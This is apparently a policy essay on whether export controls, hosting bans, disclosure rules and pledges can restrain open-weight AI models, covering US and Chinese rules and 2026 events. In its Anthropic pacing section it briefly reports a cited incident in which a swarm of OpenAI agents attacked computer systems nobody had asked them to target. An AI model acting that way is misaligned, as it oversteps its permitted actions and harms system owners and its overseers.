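In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the export of model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to send many countries closed weights trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies produced with American chips.

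Published weights were exempt, so a developer that might have needed a licence to send its model to one foreign customer could have published the same model worldwide without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) contains a similar exemption in its conditions for data-centre operators, which do not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

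The bureau also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open ones. This was sensible, because a foreign customer who couldn't buy such a model could download a better one. But it would have made the control on each closed model temporary, lasting about four to seven months if officials had judged power by performance and open models had caught up in that time. A Chinese developer could have ended the American control on a closed model by publishing a stronger open one.

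The rule never had that effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on renting chips formally removed the category for model weights. Earlier, in June 2026, the government had used its general export powers against two of Anthropic's closed models, in what Lawfare describes as the first American export control on an AI model.

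American rules on data have a similar gap. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive data, including genomic data on more than 100 people, to China and several other countries. The restrictions exclude data lawfully available to everyone in open repositories. They can therefore protect a hospital's private collection, but not a dataset researchers have already published.

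China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. It covers deploying restricted models overseas, but does not cover foreigners' use of them through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

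The Chinese exemption appears narrower than the American one. The American rule would have let developers publish new models freely, whereas the Chinese draft exempts what is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A developer might therefore need permission to publish a new model in one of the 23 categories. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

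Chinese authorities could enforce such a rule much more easily than foreign regulators, because the developers' offices and staff are in China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, until a final list takes effect. The draft has not stopped open releases so far. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

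### What Washington considered after Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived several American proposals to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered four of them in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked them all. By the time K3 appeared, some of those colleagues had left the administration and supporters of restrictions had grown more vocal. Just Security lists further options, including emergency economic powers, a ban on government use and warning letters from financial regulators.

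| Option | Whom it would bind | Effect on a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (companies that Americans may not supply without a licence) | Anyone who exports controlled goods or technology to the listed developer | None |
| Supply-chain rules | American companies that use technology from a foreign adversary | Could make business use illegal |
| Host liability | American companies that host Chinese models | None, unless the user depends on such a host |
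| Security advisory | Nobody | None, though cautious companies might stop using it |
| Emergency economic powers | Americans doing business with the developer | Depends on which transactions the order covers |
| Ban on government use | Federal agencies | Agencies would have to stop using it |

The Entity List has had the most attention. A source told Axios that listing a developer would effectively bar Americans from using its models without a licence. But the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it, and Just Security calls using export controls on imports "puzzling". Companies might still avoid a listed developer out of caution, or because ordinary technical cooperation with it could break the rules.

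One case suggests the direct effect would be small. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on the list in January 2025. The listing made it harder for the company to get American chips, but the company kept publishing its GLM models, and Americans kept downloading them.

Supply-chain rules would bind American users more directly. In 2024, the Commerce Department used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. Antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates, so the ban affected even customers who had already installed it. A downloaded model, however, keeps working without its developer's help.

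The American statute that grants the president emergency powers doesn't allow their use to block the exchange of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that limit when they stopped the first attempt to ban the video app TikTok, in 2020. No court has decided whether model weights count as informational materials.

The 2025 proposal on host liability called for an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Hardly any company could honestly give that guarantee, because nobody can yet prove that trillions of weights contain no hidden flaw. Large cloud providers would probably have dropped the models, so the order could have had the effect of a ban.

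Chinese experts doubted that any of this would work. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, a Global Times report, Zhang (2026) quotes the trade researcher Zhou Mi, who argues that restrictions would be hard to enforce because China's AI development doesn't depend entirely on American computing and because American companies benefit from Chinese models. The first reason shows that a ban would not stop Chinese developers, but it has little bearing on whether Washington could stop an American bank from using their models. The second is a better reason to expect resistance, since users of cheap models would lobby to keep them.

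By October, the government had taken no Entity List action over the alleged distillation, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors rather than a general ban. The government also continued to use Chinese models itself. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from 20 November, mentions a federal website that used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

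### Whether a ban on hosting could work

MacCarthy thinks the law can reach open models through the companies that distribute and run them. He argues that a safety review needs a way to keep failing models off the market, though he doesn't want to ban a model for being Chinese or open. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or use a model on a cloud run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all four companies.

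Congress has used this method before, in a 2024 law that threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of up to 5,000 dollars per American user if they kept distributing TikTok while it remained under Chinese ownership. Apple and Google removed the app from their American stores in January 2025 and restored it about four weeks later, after the government assured them it would not enforce the law. The episode showed that large companies quickly obey a rule with heavy penalties, but that the rule's effect depends heavily on officials' willingness to enforce it.

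The usual objection to a ban is that it would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that people around the world share weights within minutes of publication, so bad actors abroad would download them anyway. The largest models take longer to download. K3.1 Pro's full-precision files would take about 12 hours over a fast connection of one gigabit per second, and a heavily compressed version about three. But half a day's delay does not help a government that needs months to test a model and pass a rule.

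Past attempts at removal support Peng's argument. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them on a file-sharing network about a week later. Meta asked websites to take copies down, and some did, but other copies stayed available. Datasets have proved just as hard to withdraw. Several companies had trained models on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books. In August 2023, a Danish group representing publishers got it removed from its main host, but people who already had the files could keep sharing them.

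Foreign hosts are another way around an American ban. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face, and many Chinese developers publish there too. An American could download a banned model from China or send requests to a company that ran it abroad.

MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach offshore companies, but he denies that this makes a ban pointless. Laws against guns and child sexual abuse material also fail to stop every offender, but they make what they ban harder to find and riskier to possess, and keep ordinary companies from supplying it.

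How much a ban on mainstream hosting helps depends on who causes the harm. Suppose a model enables 1,000 casual users to do 1 unit of harm each and ten skilled groups to do 100 units each, for a total of 2,000 units. If the ban stops 80% of the casual users and 10% of the groups, it prevents 900 units, or 45%. If the skilled groups did all the harm, the same ban would prevent only 10% of it. A hosting ban is therefore more promising against sexual images, which many people make with little skill, than against a well-resourced group planning a biological attack.

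MacCarthy's argument is stronger when applied to the largest models, because few people own a server that can run K3.1 Pro and most would have to rent one. But a cloud company can remove a model from its own catalogue much more easily than it can discover which model a customer has loaded onto a rented machine. To enforce a complete ban, it would have to inspect its customers' private work, and many of them would object. Inspections would still miss smaller models that people run on home computers.

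Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but a government can still use export controls at the right chokepoints. Large cloud providers are a useful chokepoint for commercial services, and chips are one for training new models. Neither gives a government control over the published model files.

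### Making users disclose

A rule could also apply to companies that use a model. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the US Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. The plan would discourage such use while avoiding a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters' sources did not know whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

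Airbnb would be one of the companies affected, because it uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. It told Reuters that it relies mostly on American models and runs Chinese ones only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. This arrangement prevents Alibaba from seeing customers' messages, but it does not rule out hidden flaws in the model itself. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and welcomed the proposal, said risks remain even when companies run the models on their own systems.

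Officials would have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters, the news agency's owner, says it has "substantially retrained" the version of Qwen that it uses. Cursor built Composer 2 on a version of Kimi and sells it as its own model. Under a test like the European one, based on whether the new training used a third of the original computation, most models adapted from Chinese ones would still count as Chinese. If a new name were enough to make a model American, companies could avoid disclosure by renaming a Chinese one.

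Regulators would find breaches hard to detect, since a customer talking to a service agent usually can't tell which model is answering. They would have to rely on company records, former employees and technical comparisons between models. Large companies would probably comply anyway, because lying to a regulator is riskier than admitting they use a cheap model. Moolenaar and another committee chairman have already sent letters to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker as part of an investigation, so companies face some pressure to disclose even without a rule.

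A disclosure rule would hardly affect misuse, because a criminal group would not publish a list of its software. But the rule could persuade large American companies to choose suppliers other than Chinese developers. Chinese developers would then lose some influence and revenue, and American developers would have more reason to publish competitive models.

### Influence over the next release

Laws influence open models most before publication. A company that wants to sell in Europe has a reason to test a model there first, and MacCarthy argues that the United States could gain similar leverage by requiring safety tests for access to its market. He would also use that leverage in talks with China, since American law can't bind developers and hosts abroad. He says that when Washington exempts open models from its review, it gives away something it could have offered China in exchange for cooperation.

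China has the most direct power over the next generation of open models, because most of the leading open developers are there. If its final list requires a licence for publishing the strongest models, officials in Beijing could decide whether the rest of the world gets the weights of Kimi K4. They might refuse for safety reasons, as Amodei would sometimes want, or to keep an advantage for Chinese companies and the army, which he fears. A refusal would apply only to K4, so people everywhere could keep using K3.1 Pro.

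## How open substitutes weaken pledges, and when openness is itself a signal

A government or company that can't stop others from publishing models can still pledge to hold back itself. A successful pledge keeps a capability out of use and gives rivals a reason to trust whoever made it. Open substitutes (freely available models that do much of what the withheld one would) undermine both results. An insincere actor gives up less by pledging, broken pledges are harder for rivals to prove, and one actor's restraint prevents less harm.

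### Cheaper bluffing

Suppose two governments are each considering a pledge to go 12 months without an AI system that can break into foreign computer networks. A rival's trust is worth 500 to either government. The insincere government plans to attack other countries and values the system at 100 a month. The sincere one would only use it to test its own defences and values it at 20 a month.

| | Insincere government | Sincere government |
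|---|---|---|
| Gain from the rival's trust | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of the pledge with no substitute | 12 × 100 = 1,200 | 12 × 20 = 240 |
| Cost if an open substitute arrives after 3 months | 3 × 100 = 300 | 3 × 20 = 60 |

Without an open substitute, only a sincere government gains by pledging, so its rival can believe the pledge. If an equally good open model comes out after three months, and the pledge allows its use, sincere and insincere governments each give up only three months of use. Both then gain by pledging, so the rival learns nothing from the pledge. A longer pledge would not help, because a government that pledged for five years would still give up only three months of use.

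This hurts the sincere government most. Once the rival realises that any government would make the pledge, it has no reason to reward one that does, and the sincere government loses a way to earn trust.

With these numbers, the pledge stops working if the substitute arrives in less than five months. The usual lag of four to seven months falls on both sides of that limit, since the insincere government would lose 400 by waiting four months and 700 by waiting seven. Whether the pledge works depends on how long the government expected to wait when it made the pledge. A rival that expects no substitute for a year may trust a government that expects one next month.

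Bluffing is also worthwhile only if the substitute has at least about 78% of the withheld system's value. At 60%, the insincere government would lose 100 a month for three months and 40 a month for nine, a total of 660, so it still would not pledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro may come that close to the best closed hacking models of mid-2026, but no open model can replace a system that a government has trained on secret intelligence about an enemy's networks.

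Powerful actors often have several ways to get a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models these as independent routes, such as theft, distillation and a competitor's release. If each of three routes would take three years on average, the first would succeed after one year on average. The state that rivals fear most probably has the most routes, so it may give up the least by pledging.

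Commey mainly asks whom a developer delays by withholding a model. Under the baseline assumptions, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, compared with 50% for an ordinary defender. These figures come from assumed rates, not measurements. Withholding could therefore give skilled attackers an advantage, but it could still stop casual criminals, who have few alternatives. When Commey varied the assumptions, each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, was best under some of them.

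### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

The two governments could instead pledge not to use the capability at all, whatever its source. If the rival could check this, the insincere government would again lose 1,200 by pledging. But the sincere government would also lose more than under the narrower pledge, because it would have to do without a tool that everyone else could download. Suppose its need for the tool rises from 20 to 50 a month once criminals have the open model. It would then lose 3 × 20 + 9 × 50 = 510 under the wider pledge, slightly more than trust is worth, so neither government would pledge.

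Honest states often face this difficulty when they try to reassure others. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) compares reassurance with signals of resolve, which show that a state is willing to fight. A state that really will fight loses nothing by making a public threat, because it will never have to back down. It may also send troops, which would be useful in the war. But a peaceful state that gives up weapons becomes more vulnerable to all other states, including those that had no part in the dispute.

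Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary, and some experimental evidence supports this. Yoder cites studies in which people punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all.

Changes in power also make reassurance difficult. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to stop. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, when American observers could not tell whether it cooperated because of its aims or its relative weakness. Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty with advanced AI, which they call the type shift problem. A government may sincerely promise restraint today, but its leaders may later be replaced or change their aims once they have overwhelming power.

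Open models may make this problem less severe. If other countries can download a model nearly as good as the leader's within months, the leader is less likely to become overwhelmingly powerful, and its rivals need less reassurance. Those rivals still have to worry about a country with far more chips or a much better secret model.

Yoder's third obstacle is that outsiders may not know what an action is for. A state making a threat wants its rival to know exactly what it cares about, so that it gets the right concessions, but a state hiding hostile aims benefits from confusion. Nazi Germany, for instance, presented its early expansion as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. A government that uses a hacking model despite pledging not to could similarly say it was testing its defences.

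One way to keep reassurance possible, Yoder suggests, is for a wary state to maintain some limited opposition whatever its rival does, so that a hostile rival gains less by pretending. In the earlier illustration, suppose this caution halves the value of trust to 250. Even with an open substitute after three months, the insincere government would no longer accept a loss of 300, but the sincere one would still accept a loss of 60, so the pledge would be credible again.

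### Harder attribution

Open models also make a broken pledge harder to detect. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance of a breach, and that a breach would have a 90% chance of leading to a visible use of the capability, such as a cyberattack that would normally require a large team of experts. This example compares a world in which few others have the capability with one in which anyone can download it.

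| | Few others have the capability | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing such an attack if the government kept its pledge | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a breach and a visible attack | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Chance of no breach but a visible attack | 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% |
| Chance of a breach, given a visible attack | 18 ÷ (18 + 4) = 82% | 18 ÷ (18 + 48) = 27% |

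An attack in the first world is strong evidence that the government broke its word, but in the second, a criminal gang with an open model is a more likely culprit. Few allies would impose sanctions over a 27% chance that the government was responsible, so the government risks less by cheating. If the rival punished every such attack, 73% of its punishments would fall on an honest government, giving honest governments another reason not to pledge.

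Repeated attacks would provide more evidence, though the rival would need eight independent ones to become as suspicious as a single attack would make it in the first world. But attacks are often related, and the rival would learn little more about the government from eight intrusions by the same gang than from one.

Investigators can sometimes rule out open models. If an attack required skills that no public model had, there would be far fewer innocent explanations. A government that used its newest system might therefore be easy to identify for several months, until open models caught up. Independent tests such as AISI's help by showing what open models could do on a given date.

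Even a quiet period provides some reassurance. If the rival saw no such attack in the second world, its estimate of a breach would fall from 20% to 6%. But an honest government cannot ensure a quiet period when anyone else can carry out an attack.

### Many hands and the unilateralist's curse

The earlier example of ten developers showed that a dangerous release becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. One developer's pledge therefore makes less difference. The table assumes that each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model.

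| Developers who might release the model | Chance that none does | Chance if one pledges not to and keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 81% |
| 15 | 21% | 23% |

Twelve of the fifteen developers would have to abstain to restore the 73% chance that no one releases the model. A rule that cut each developer's chance of releasing it from 10% to 2% would raise that figure to 74% without requiring anyone to abstain completely.

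*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the number of organisations creating open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number creating closed ones. But only about a dozen can produce the strongest open models, and their decisions are not independent. A competitor's release may encourage others to publish, and officials in Beijing could stop several companies at once. If all fifteen developers in the example always made the same choice, the chance of no release would be 90%.

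The example treats each release as a random event, but the problem can arise even if every developer is careful and wants to help everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone who has badly underestimated the harm.

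They give the example of Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so earlier, but Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The population exploded and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The theory resembles a known problem with auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes that a winning bidder may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues model the equivalent for public decisions. An action has a true value *V*, and each person estimates it with a random error *d*. Each acts if *V* + *d* is positive. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful action is beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is

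1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of making this mistake. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 93% with fifteen.

AI companies also expect to benefit from their releases, which makes the problem worse. Suppose each of four developers would gain 0.5 units from publishing a model that would do 1 unit of harm to the world. If each counts that gain, its chance of publishing rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one publishes rises from about 50% to 77%.

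Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, for example by sharing their evidence, holding a vote, or acting only if the benefits seem large. In one version of the model, the best rule for two people is to act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54, and for four people the threshold rises to 1. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would avoid much of the harm because the others could no longer make the same mistake.

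Scientists have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 produced guidelines. The developers of open models are commercial rivals in different countries, so they would probably find a similar agreement much harder to reach.

Others object that people acting alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would probably have opposed the leak. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone usually does good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to independent action.

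The objection is stronger for ordinary models than for dangerous ones. If a release would do good, fifteen possible publishers make it more likely that someone will go ahead when others are too cautious. The same reasoning counts against giving too many people a veto. If fifteen regulators all had to approve a harmless model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one would block it 79% of the time.

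### What earlier arms control suggests about AI

Governments have faced similar problems with other technologies that have both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 such technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. When the uses look alike, inspectors must examine them closely to detect cheating, and if the technology is also widespread, they may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

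| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements faced few technical obstacles | Warships between the world wars: countries relied on intelligence instead of inspectors |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: countries accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s: repeated talks failed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". Early satellites had few uses, and the United States could usually identify their purpose, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 didn't need to provide for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, but the United States insisted that the shuttle was a civilian vehicle. American officials also feared that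 closer inspections would reveal military and commercial secrets. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Military and civilian rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. Talks on a missile freeze failed in the 1960s because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for weapons and space exploration. Military missiles later moved into underground silos, while civilian rockets grew larger and kept using well-known launch sites. By the 1970s the United States had stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits.

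Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and only five fell into the dead zone. States did agree on a treaty for one of these, biotechnology, though the problems with verifying it fit their argument. The pattern is useful evidence, but it does not rule out an AI agreement.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems may look the same until someone examines their software. They suggest that countries limit how people use AI instead of which systems they have, although others would then discover violations only after the damage was done. Open models make this advice harder to follow for cyberattacks, because investigators may not know who was responsible. The advice works better for acts that few private groups could carry out, such as launching a long-range missile.

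But open weights can also make inspection easier, because a country can let foreigners test a published model without revealing any secret weights. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) argues that open models are a practical place for the two countries to start cooperating, because outsiders can verify claims about them and both sides have interests at stake. For example, American and Chinese institutes could run the same tests on Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and compare results without visiting the company. They would learn little about either country's private models, but they could practise agreeing on what counts as dangerous.

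### Open release as a signal

Publishing a model's weights has two advantages over making a promise: anyone can check that the files are available, and the developer can't take them back. A company that says customers will always be able to run a model without its help can prove it by publishing the weights, though it will lose some sales. Those losses matter because training a frontier open-weight model costs about 200 million dollars, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026).

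A release is much weaker evidence of restraint, because a company can publish one model and keep a better one private. For example, the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how outsiders learned about Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to publish a 244-page report on it. They could not have discovered it by examining the models Anthropic had already released.

Publishing a model may even cost less for a company that is hiding a better one. Suppose a reputation for openness is worth 50. A company that publishes its best model loses 100 in sales, while one that publishes its second-best and keeps its best to sell loses only 30. Only the second company gains by publishing, so outsiders would be wrong to take its release as proof that it has nothing better.

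Other motives make a release still harder to interpret. Moonshot and its competitors want customers and prestige, and governments may support open models for strategic reasons. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes China's support for open weights as partly a hedge against American restrictions on computing exports. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* notes that both countries' AI plans call for open models and describes these models as increasingly important to the countries' international influence. Friendly and hostile governments could both want these benefits, so support for open releases reveals little about a government's intentions.

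Outsiders may still read a release as a message. The Jamestown Foundation reports that when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. The same month, Xi Jinping called on people to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster, 2026) discusses how observers tried to infer the government's next steps from that line. CSET warns that countries can send signals unintentionally, and an ordinary commercial release may be one such signal.

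A long series of releases is better evidence than a single one. If a developer regularly publishes models close to the frontier, any much better model it is hiding would have to be ahead of most of the world. If it suddenly stops publishing, its rivals have a reason to look more closely, although the developer may only want to earn more money.

### Pledges that keep their force

A pledge can remain credible if it concerns something that people can't download. The table compares several kinds.

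| Pledge | Effect of an open substitute on the pledge's cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Not to build or release a model | Much lower | Whether the model is public, but not whether it exists in secret |
| Not to use a capability from any source | May become too high for an honest actor | Very little, because others can use it too |
| To delete a model | Much lower | Almost nothing |
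| To limit large groups of AI chips | About the same, or higher | Chip sales, power use and data centres |
| To keep AI out of certain weapons | About the same | Military rules, exercises and recovered weapons, but not all software |
| To admit inspectors | About the same | Whether the inspectors get the access they need |

Promises to delete models are especially weak. In *The Closing Window*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) explains that developers routinely make many copies of a model's weights during training. A company that deleted every copy could not reliably prove it. Patell and Guest add that observers who knew about a country's declared models would still need evidence that it had no secret ones, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power.

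Chips are easier to track, especially the 10,000 to 100,000 that Barnett estimates a frontier model may need for training. A country that agrees to limit its large data centres gives up computing capacity that no open release can replace. A better open model may even increase the sacrifice, because each chip can then do more useful work.

Chips could also serve as the assets in Patell and Guest's escrow proposal. A country would keep some of its chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the owner broke its promise. This would work badly if the owner could take them back by force, or if cheating were worth far more than the chips.

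Chip pledges have other weaknesses. Smuggled chips may not appear in any records, and governments may refuse to let rivals into military data centres. Better training methods would also erode the limits, perhaps much faster than the institute's draft treaty allows for. The treaty is based on a threefold improvement each year, but Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold. Even so, the distinction between training and running a model would be useful in much milder agreements.

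A promise to keep AI out of a weapon is still a sacrifice when open models are available, because a model is only one part of an autonomous weapon. An army also needs sensors, vehicles, testing and trained crews. If it pledges not to let AI choose targets, it gives up the same military advantage whether it built the model or downloaded it. Outsiders would find the pledge difficult to check because a software update could turn a permitted system into a banned one. They would have to rely partly on evidence from military exercises and weapons recovered after a battle.

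A country may benefit from keeping such a promise. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that security experts are less likely to escalate after a human mistake than after one by an AI-directed system. If this is right, a country that leaves decisions to people is somewhat less likely to face escalation if it shoots down an aircraft by accident. A government that secretly hands those decisions to AI would lose this protection if others found out.

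Inspectors can also help with the attribution problem. In the earlier illustration, an attack left a 27% chance that the government had broken its pledge, because anyone could download a suitable model. Suppose inspectors then visit its data centres, where they would find evidence of a banned project in 70% of real breaches and raise a false alarm in 2% of cases without one. Finding such evidence would raise the chance of a breach to 93%, while finding none would lower it to 10%. These odds are plausible only for a project that needs a large data centre, since inspectors would have little chance of finding a downloaded model on a few hard drives.

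## How restrictions and pledges fared in 2026

In 2026, the US government cut foreigners off from two American models, Anthropic slowed some of its own work, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed keeping people in control of AI. Open models limited what these measures could achieve, but sudden policy changes, rivals with closed models and vague wording usually weakened them more and sooner.

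### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop everyone except US nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners working for American companies and security experts in allied countries. Anthropic switched both models off for all users the next day, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how quickly the policy changed:

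| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order asks AI companies to submit new models for voluntary safety tests |
| 5 June | A directive tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 13 June | Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
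| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available worldwide |

The order bound only Anthropic, but investors and other governments could also draw conclusions from it. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, thinks they received a mixed signal, because the administration generally favoured deregulation but also feared that China would gain access to the best American models. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the 2 June order. Fortune (2026) reports that he told journalists he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. About three weeks later, his officials forced two of the strongest American models off the market.

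The order was also poor evidence of American restraint, because it kept the models from foreigners but left the US government free to use them. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that Washington wanted to keep a weapon for itself.

Most of the immediate harm fell on others. Anthropic could not sell its best products, and the EU lost access to Mythos, which Anthropic had offered it only days earlier after weeks of negotiation. Foreign AI safety institutes also lost access, which Chatham House says weakened the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis.

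The order may hurt the United States more in the long run. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the order showed potential customers the danger of relying on American frontier models for anything essential. This view was especially common in Europe, and many more American businesses began talking about open models.

No open model could replace Mythos 5 during those weeks. One security firm had said that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos, but Kahn points out that the firm's researchers seemed to be describing only one skill, finding flaws in software. Mythos could also combine several flaws into a working attack and carry it out by itself. Kahn saw no sign that GLM-5.2 could do this, but expected some open model to do so within months.

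Developers released several stronger open models over the rest of the year:

| Model | Weights published | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July | Well behind the best American models on AISI's simulated company network |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | About level with Mythos 5 on AISI's newest networks |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1 December | About level with Fable 5 on Raschka's general index |

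K3.1 Pro came out 145 days after the order and matched Mythos 5, even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training. Keeping both models off the market could have delayed public access to that level of hacking skill by at most 145 days, and the government lifted the order after 18 days. Open models therefore meant that a longer order could have achieved little, but they probably don't explain why this one ended so soon.

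In June, a customer who lost Fable 5 could find a closer replacement among other companies' closed models than among open ones. But OpenAI was also limiting the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request, so switching to another American supplier carried the same political risk. Downloading an open model avoided that risk, although Kahn notes that the most capable open models were Chinese and that Washington might later stop American firms from using them.

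### Anthropic's pacing commitments

Anthropic's own restraint began with a problem that many people in the industry had recognised. In July, Dario Amodei and 1,385 other employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to control it. The signatories said competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

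In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted every frontier company to admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to coordinate globally where possible.

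These evaluators have roughly the same access as employees. They report incidents, examine how the company trains its models, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic gave this access to six staff from METR, and wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions.

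Amodei announced two more commitments on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable, a wait the company described as an experiment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security.

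| Commitment | What Anthropic gives up | What makes it credible |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Secrecy and staff time for as long as they stay | They can report broken promises, and removing them would attract attention |
| Six-week delay | Time in a close race | Anthropic cannot recover the lost weeks |
| 14-day wait | Some research speed after each new model | Anthropic could lose trust if evaluators caught it using a model early |

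The evaluators make the other two commitments more believable, because customers can see when a model goes on sale but not when its training began or whether researchers used it on the tenth day.

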